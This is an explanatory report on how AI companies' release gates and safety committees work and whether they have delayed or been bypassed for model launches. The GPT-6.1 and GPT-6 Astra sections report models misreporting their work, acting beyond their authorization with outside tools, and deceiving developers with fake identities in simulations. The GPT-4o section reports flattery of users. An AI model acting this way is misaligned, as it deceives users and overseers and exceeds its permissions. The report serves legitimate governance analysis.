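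Suppose Amodei and the RSO approved Larch in a Risk Report, despite staff warnings that attackers could get past its filter. The trustees have no veto, so they couldn't block the release themselves. They could tell Amodei that they disagree, and they could ask the board, which supervises management, to order a delay. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove the ones they elected, find replacements and hope that the new majority would act, but Larch could be on sale before the new directors first met.

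The trustees can't shorten this process by dismissing Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once its powers had fully phased in (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the 2026 prospectus doesn't give the Trust that power either.

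The trustees' power to choose directors can still affect a release. Directors have a reason to listen to trustees who can end their appointments, and the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. Over several years this power could matter more than a veto, because a board that cares about safety can pick a cautious chief executive and insist on better testing. But it is poorly suited to a dispute about one launch, since few trustees would replace most of a board to get four more weeks of work on a filter.

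The directors they choose also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. Anthropic's board has to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' interests in safety decisions. An Anthropic director could therefore properly weigh the revenue lost by holding Larch, and could also properly vote to hold it. Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

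It is uncertain how well the trustees could judge a safety report. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the Trust. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists three more trustees: Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October 2026. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's SSC. Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can partly make up for this by asking for an outside review, but they would first have to recognise that a report needed one.

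### What the share offering revealed about the Trust

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must explain who controls them, and Anthropic first did so publicly in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October.

Under the new structure, the Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors get one vote per share but can't outvote the founders even if they all agree, so they would struggle to force a faster launch by voting. They could still sell their shares.

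The filing also explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A release probably counts as a management decision. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees the right to approve certain Risk Reports and a say in choosing outside reviewers. The board can change this policy after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent, so the trustees could lose both powers even if they objected. They could respond by replacing directors.

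The majority held by the Trust's directors may also be less secure than it sounds. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board, in a statement that the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston quotes. But by 7 October one of the Trust's four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected. If the two groups had disagreed about a release, the vote would have been tied, and Amodei could have broken the tie in his own favor because the chief executive had that power. This was the arrangement before the listing, and loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter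 again before the shares went on sale.

It is also unclear who could abolish the Trust. Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could do so. The charter that loops examined in October contained no such power. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the Trust must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. After reading the October filing, Zvi concluded that the founders could overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees, who have a special class of shares for certain matters, voted with them. If Zvi is right, the Trust is well protected against outside investors but much less protected against the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

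The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both hold seats that the Trust fills, and neither works for Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no part in approving a Risk Report or a release, so it resembles OpenAI's SSC only on paper. It could still recommend that the full board step in.

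### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its release gate is part of a much larger company's management. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Under the February 2025 version, a model that has reached one of these levels can be generally released only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

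A release that has to wait for a review body's finding has a real gate, at least on paper. Google DeepMind's framework gives three examples of suitable bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The framework doesn't assign models to particular councils, so an outsider can't predict which one would rule on a given model. If one council had doubts, the company might be able to take the case to another.

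Insiders run the two DeepMind councils. In April 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, while Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior responsibility executive, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. At the time, DeepMind said that Legg's council made recommendations and that the other advised research and product teams. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile with a power to refuse a launch, though the councils may give advice early in a project and approval at the end.

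The framework also doesn't explain what happens if Google's chief executive wants to release a model that a council has rejected. A manager can normally overrule a committee of subordinates, and DeepMind has no separate board to protect its councils. Its founders spent years seeking more independence from Google, but the talks ended without a deal, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021.

### Meta and xAI

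Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 describes what happens at each risk level more clearly than who decides. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes that Meta lists, Meta rates the risk "critical" and stops development. If the model would make such a catastrophe significantly easier without fully enabling it, Meta rates the risk "high" and doesn't release the model. Staff and outside experts contribute to the assessment. Senior decision-makers review it and can approve the model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards.

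The framework doesn't name these decision-makers or list their posts. It matters a great deal whether they include the head of the team that built the model, or someone whose main job is safety. The framework also has no rule for resolving disagreements among them. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so a refusal by his subordinates would probably last only as long as he supported it.

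xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which relies partly on numerical limits. One condition for deployment is that a model answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in a test, such as requests for help with weapons. Another is that it lies less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. An outsider with the same tests could check these limits without knowing anything about xAI's management. But the second limit is very lenient, and a model could meet both and still be dangerous in ways that the tests don't cover.

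The framework provides for "risk owners", employees who are each responsible for reducing a particular risk. It doesn't explicitly give them the power to refuse a release, and it doesn't identify an executive who decides when a risk owner objects. If Larch met both limits but its risk owner still thought the filter was too weak, the framework wouldn't determine whether Larch could be released.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

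Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, applies to its most capable models. Staff check each one for dangerous abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and autonomous action. They rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. To recommend deployment, they must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

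This rule identifies the deciders by their function, which is more than Meta or xAI does. But it gives no role to anyone outside management, and because the deciders can delegate, a fairly junior person could approve a release. Microsoft also sells models built by other companies. It can refuse to offer one to its customers, but the developer can still release it elsewhere.

Microsoft once had a more direct say over OpenAI's models, through the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in 2024 that the DSB was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. It also reviewed changes to existing models, including some enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023. People at both companies understood that the board's approval was required, though later disputes showed that they could get around it.

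Neither company appears to have published the DSB's charter, membership or voting rule, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's members could block a release. They could have if each company had half the votes and a release needed a majority. But if OpenAI's members could go ahead after a tie, Microsoft's were only advisers. Microsoft's members were not independent in either case, because their employer had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and wanted to use OpenAI's models in its own products. But they had a reason to object to a faulty model that would have embarrassed Microsoft, and unlike OpenAI's staff, they didn't answer to Sam Altman.

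The DSB may no longer exist. When Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership in October 2025, they described an expert panel to verify any claim that OpenAI had built AGI but didn't mention the DSB. In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI assigns review to its Safety Advisory Group and the SSC. Neither company seems to have announced that the board has closed.

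### The arrangements side by side

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks. "Not disclosed" means the company's framework, or its public account of the body, leaves the point unspecified.

| Body | Members from outside management | Binding or advisory | Releases covered | Override rule | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chief executive and RSO | None | Binding | Plans that depend on a Risk Report; the RSO also approves "relevant" deployments | Not disclosed if the two disagree | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions |
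| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | All trustees and most directors | Binding if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise informed afterwards | Those that depend on the marginal-risk argument | None stated, but the board can change the policy | No duty to publish their votes |
| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Not disclosed; known leaders are insiders | Binding on paper | Models that reach a critical capability level, including some internal uses | Not disclosed | The framework and model reports, but no council decisions |
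| Meta: senior decision-makers | Not disclosed | Binding | Frontier models | Not disclosed | The framework, but no names |
| Microsoft: executive officers or delegates | None | Binding | Its most capable models | Not disclosed | The framework, but no individual approvals |
| xAI: risk owners | None | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Numerical limits, but no names |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: DSB | Not disclosed | Approval expected before release | New OpenAI models and some enhancements | Not disclosed | No charter, members or votes |
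| OpenAI: SSC | All known members | Binding | Any release | None stated; the Foundation's full board may have the power | The state's memorandum, but not the contract behind it |

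## Have the gates delayed releases?

At OpenAI, at least, gates have delayed releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. OpenAI's management has also postponed or cancelled releases for safety reasons, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted powerful models to chosen customers. Only Kolter's testimony directly shows a review committee changing when a model came out, although news reports tend to treat all of these cases as AI companies holding back.

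### Kolter's testimony

Before the trial, outsiders knew that the SSC could delay a release but not whether it ever had. OpenAI (2025) restated this power in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. In November 2025, days after the attorneys general announced their agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He wouldn't say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

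Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes. Many other times, he said, it had asked for information or data before its final review, and this had also delayed models. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

There are good reasons to believe him, since he was under oath, he gave a number, and the campaigners who publicised his answer are critics of OpenAI who would have preferred a stronger committee. But he has an interest in making the committee look effective, and OpenAI has published no minutes or letters to confirm his account. The words "sort of" also leave unclear how formal the requests were. The committee might have voted on a written resolution, or Kolter might have told executives in a meeting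 that it wanted more time.

Kolter spoke of requests both times, although the California memorandum lets the SSC require a halt. The lack of pushback suggests that OpenAI did as the committee asked, in which case the difference had no effect. But the lack of pushback also means that the committee's power over an unwilling chief executive is untested, as far as outsiders know.

Delays caused by questions may have been more common than formal ones. Suppose the SSC reviews Larch, the invented model due out on 1 March, and asks whether the new filter works in languages other than English. Nobody has checked, and the tests take ten days. Larch launches on 11 March, so the committee has delayed it without objecting to anything. How often this has happened is unclear, because Kolter's "many" could refer to all the times the committee asked for data or only to the times when a request delayed a model.

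Kolter also mentioned a "final review", which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require the SSC to conduct. His answer suggests that the SSC reviews at least some models as a regular last step, and that those models aren't released until it has finished.

The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, when, for how long, and why. Not For Private Gain treats the two requests as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the memorandum, but both could have come before the memorandum existed, since the SSC could already delay releases in September 2024.

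### How many releases could the committee have delayed?

Two formal requests would mean one thing if OpenAI had released three models and another if it had released fifty. Between September 2024, when the SSC became an oversight committee, and Kolter's testimony 20 months later, OpenAI launched 12 main language models or groups of models:

- **2024:** o1
- **2025:** o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 with o4-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2
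- **2026, to 12 May:** GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

This count treats a preview and the finished model as one release. It leaves out products that OpenAI built on its models or that raised their own safety questions, such as the video generators Sora and Sora 2 and the agents Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent. Adding those five gives 17, and including every smaller or specialised version would bring the total above 20.

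If each formal request concerned a different model, the committee asked for a delay in about one in six of the 12 main releases, or one in nine of the 17. The true rate depends on how many of these releases the SSC reviewed. OpenAI has said the SSC oversees "major" releases but hasn't defined the word, and some of these launches were small steps. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a committee of part-time directors might reasonably have spent little time on it. If the SSC held a full review for only six models, it asked for a delay in a third of them. The list also leaves out any model the committee stopped for good, since OpenAI would never have launched it.

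### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a model failing its safety tests came four months after the testimony. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

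OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns after testing the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intent. CNA reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive, and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went beyond its "scope authorization" by continuing tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

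These faults can compound each other. An agent asked to update a spreadsheet might find the file locked, open it with a password it came across elsewhere, and report that the update went normally, so the user wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. A lazy agent would have stopped at the locked file. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI may have made it less careful about permission by making it more persistent. Jain's statement didn't include scores or specify where the bar was. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of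 London, supported the decision but pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

Reports differed on whether the decision was a delay or a cancellation. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it cancelled that version. But it hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The decision was separate from OpenAI's pause in training other models, announced the week before.

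OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the cancellation. The original launch was planned for October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an update, depending on the intended date. The hold covered only the top model. OpenAI still upgraded its cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference that week, as Webtekno noted in *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

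In the meantime, customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

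It's unclear how far the extra weeks fixed the faults. OpenAI reported in GPT-6.2 Astra's system card that the model had a greater tendency to omit known obstacles, a problem similar to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying problem. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests.

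Barez also said that outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI had made the decision. Press reports quoted Jain and Sam Altman, the chief executive, and credited researchers with raising the concerns, but described no vote or request by the SSC. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that "we" had held back. In the same account, OpenAI mentioned the SSC's oversight in general terms but didn't connect the committee to this decision. The SSC could have asked for the hold in private, as it had done for other models. Until someone discloses such a request, the hold should be classed as a management decision.

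### Two other postponements at OpenAI

GPT-6 Astra had itself been late. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It said it would slow the model's development and add tests and security before any release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required safeguards during development at that level, so a written rule affected the schedule, regardless of who applied it.

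OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't measure any delay. There probably was one, because a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. The first customers got the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. They were a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By then, OpenAI had decided that the model did reach Critical. It restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, so the wider release was also conditional.

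The other postponement was of OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025, which anyone would be able to download and run. OpenAI had already moved the launch once that summer, Samaa TV reported. On 11 July, with the release due the following week, Altman announced that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model "phenomenal" but explained that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw it later (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

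OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025 under the name gpt-oss, about three weeks after the date Altman had abandoned. Its researchers had trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker might achieve. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" threshold. The extra time doesn't seem to have uncovered a reason to refuse the release, but OpenAI still had to check before publishing the weights, because it could not recall them afterwards.

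This delay falls within the period Kolter testified about. It could have resulted from one of his two formal requests, from the committee's questions, or from a decision Altman made without the committee. Altman announced it as the company's own choice. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra came after the testimony, so neither can be among Kolter's cases.

### Releases to chosen customers

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos, its model with the strongest cyber abilities. According to ITPro, it refused to release Mythos to the public and offered it only to approved organisations. Anthropic released a safer version in June 2026, and Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative". That version was evidently Fable 5, which went on general sale that month and shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. The main difference is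 that Anthropic partly removes Fable 5's safeguards for Mythos customers.

Anthropic first refused a public release and later approved one with conditions, though the approved organisations may not have faced any delay. The length of any public delay can't be measured because Anthropic never gave a date for a public launch of the unrestricted model. It also hasn't published an account of who made the decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy gives such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so management most likely made this one.

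Google has made a similar choice with Flash Cyber, which it offers only to vetted professionals who defend computer systems. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the abilities business customers can buy off the shelf are deliberately a step behind what the companies know their models can do. Limiting access in this way is a real restriction on release, but it is easier for a company to accept than a full halt because the company can still earn money from the model and learn how people use it.

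Governments have also caused some restrictions. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and at first gave access only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. It expected to widen access within weeks. Altman supported extensive safety testing but said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. That same month, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after the government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Two weeks later, the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again.

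Neither case shows a company's own gate delaying a release. OpenAI had presented GPT-5.6 to the government before the launch and evidently considered it ready. Anthropic had already released its models.

### Slow releases without a known delay

GPT-4 is the usual historical example of a careful release, but outsiders can't tell how much time, if any, reviewers added. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and further work by staff and outside experts. That is long by recent standards, since in 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in 75 days, with a cancelled model in between. But OpenAI had announced no launch date for GPT-4 to measure a delay against, and the same months of work made the model more useful as well as safer, so the product needed some of that time anyway.

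A missed release date isn't always due to safety concerns either. In 2025 Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. A company with a disappointing model could be tempted to blame the delay on safety because that sounds better. When a company says it is delaying a release for safety, test results are therefore more useful evidence than a press statement.

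The table sorts the cases by who made the decision and how far the release went. "Management" includes cases where the company announced the decision without identifying a committee.

| Model | Kind of case | Planned date | What happened | Length of delay | Stated reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI requests, models not named | Committee delay (SSC) | Not disclosed | The SSC formally requested delays | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Kolter's sworn testimony, quoted by Not For Private Gain |
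| Other OpenAI models, number unknown | Committee delay (SSC) | Not disclosed | Requests for data held up the final review | Not disclosed | The committee wanted more information | The same testimony |
| OpenAI's open-weight model (gpt-oss) | Management delay | Mid-July 2025, after an earlier slip | Released 5 August 2025 | About three weeks | More tests of high-risk areas | Altman's announcement, reported by The Decoder |
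| GPT-6 Astra | Management delay, then limited release | Not disclosed | First customers on 3 September 2026 | Unknown; 27 days from announcement to release | Possible Critical cyber ability | OpenAI and a White House official, reported by Axios |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Management cancellation | October 2026 | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Two and a half to seven weeks until the replacement | Deception and acting without permission | Jain's statement, reported by CBS News |
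| Claude Mythos | Limited release by management | None for the public | Approved organisations only; safer version in June 2026 | Cannot be measured | Cyber abilities | ITPro and Axios |
| Google's Flash Cyber | Limited release by management | Not disclosed | Vetted defenders only | Cannot be measured | Cyber abilities | Futurum Group |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited release at the government's request | June 2026 | Vetted partners first | Weeks, by OpenAI's estimate | National security | OpenAI's announcement, reported by TechCentral |

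### Are the delays publicity?

Sceptics suspect that AI companies announce safety delays to make their models sound powerful. The suspicion goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it nine months later. The August 2026 announcement about GPT-6 Astra fits the pattern fairly well. OpenAI took the story to Axios first, in effect claiming that its next model might be able to break into well-defended computers. Less than four weeks later, the model was on sale to its first customers. As Axios observed in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but not stopping.

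The publicity charge fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI said that the model overstepped its instructions and gave users an inaccurate account of its work, which is bad publicity for an agent that businesses are supposed to trust with their files. The timing was also bad, because Altman was due to give the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference the next day, as Beaumont noted in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, and would have no new top model to talk about. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) anticipated the charge and replied that many people working on AI really believe it is dangerous, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Jackson also saw a financial cost in the delay, since some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson's larger complaint was that a private company should not be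 making this decision alone.

OpenAI also lost ground to its rivals. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost less and passed it on an overall index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 on that index, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 65 for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 62. OpenAI gave up the chance to narrow the gap in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody has published a score for that model, so it's impossible to tell how much difference it would have made.

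OpenAI's spending on safety is weaker evidence. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company valued at more than a trillion dollars, which could spend as much on an advertising campaign.

Kolter's two requests are the hardest cases to explain as publicity, because OpenAI never publicised them. Kolter had refused to discuss the subject with a reporter six months earlier, and the public learned of the requests only because Elon Musk had sued the company. If OpenAI's committee existed mainly to impress people, Kolter would have had reason to mention them. The secrecy also means that the public record is incomplete, and other companies may have delayed models without telling anyone.

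A company can hold back a model for one reason and announce the decision for another. OpenAI could have held GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results and then given the Journal an interview to get credit. Zvi praised the company for cancelling the release and for publicizing the decision, since an open admission makes it easier for competitors to slow down too.

The GPT-6.1 cancellation could also have been an ordinary product decision. Altman told CNBC that it was "normal course" and that OpenAI wasn't shipping the model because it would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an agent that ignores their limits and misreports its work, so a company with no safety reviewers might also have held it back to protect its sales. The SSC's requests could be better evidence of whether gates delay releases if OpenAI disclosed the reasons for them, particularly if one of the models would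 have sold well.

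## When has a gate been skipped or overruled, or its standard changed?

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board, the review body it shared with OpenAI, had approved the model. This is the best-documented case of a company skipping a gate. There is no public record of executives releasing a model after a review committee had formally refused it. The closest case is a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched despite some of its testers' doubts. Changes to the standard are easier to find, because companies publish their safety frameworks and outsiders can compare the versions.

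### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had set up the DSB's review process in 2021. Models above certain capability thresholds were supposed to go through it before their first release.

In a June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that he had heard Microsoft tested the new Bing in India without the DSB's approval. By his account, the DSB learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the DSB had approved GPT-4 before Microsoft first released it in early 2023.

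According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft also told a reporter in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Even if that was true in 2020, the feature could have switched to GPT-4 two years later.

The company later reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

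Shaw mentions a predecessor to the DSB, so the board may not have had its later name and form in 2022. This matters little because Microsoft itself dates the review process to 2021.

A technical lock could have stopped Microsoft by preventing the model from running for outside users until the reviewers had entered their approval. A written rule could not physically do so, because Microsoft had access to the model and a search engine to put it in. The rules would also have to count a small trial on real users as a release, or a company could call almost anything a test. The board's inaction afterwards was a separate failure. If a rule had automatically taken any unreviewed model offline until its review was complete, the board would not have had to confront Microsoft.

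### What the witnesses knew about GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, a faster, cheaper version of GPT-4. Whether it needed the DSB's review became an issue in *Musk v. Altman*.

The most direct evidence comes from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the head of legal, whose account didn't match Altman's. She also complained more broadly that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej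 Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her testimony is evidence that Altman gave her false information about the gate, but it doesn't establish that the model launched without a review.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had included the episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". But the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, shows that he had no independent knowledge of it. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and he had never asked Kwon about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, Sutskever said he didn't know. He also conceded that he hadn't really known whether Altman supported or opposed a review.

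The more serious charge came from Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, who contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. He had no knowledge of the launch, so his answer is an opinion about what boards should tolerate.

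Two witnesses with experience inside OpenAI testified on the same day. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on its AGI Readiness team, said the company had become less focused on research and more on products, and had closed her team at the end of 2024. McCauley said by video that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Neither account, as reported, shows whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley's account makes Murati's more believable, because both describe Altman as unreliable on matters that a reviewer needs to know about.

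There is a reasonable case for exempting a cheaper version of a model that has already passed, but the person who wants the launch shouldn't decide on the exemption or report someone else's decision. A written ruling from the reviewers would have prevented the dispute. OpenAI's 2025 framework moves in that direction. It covers incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and it gives the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) the final say when it is unclear whether a model needs review, so someone in Murati's position could now ask to see the group's ruling.

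### GPT-4o: a fixed launch date and a flattering update

OpenAI can also hold a review but leave too little time for it. Before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to three anonymous sources in a report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The obvious remedy is to set the launch date only after the tests are finished, or at least to let the testers move it.

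The better-known failure came a year later, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that flattered users, praising their poor ideas and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

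OpenAI says the update did well on its standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so they had only their impression to weigh against the good results. The company launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

This was a weak kind of override, because the testers weren't a review committee and OpenAI's account doesn't include any recommendation from them to hold the launch. They hadn't identified flattery as the problem, but they had noticed something real that didn't show up in the metrics, and OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

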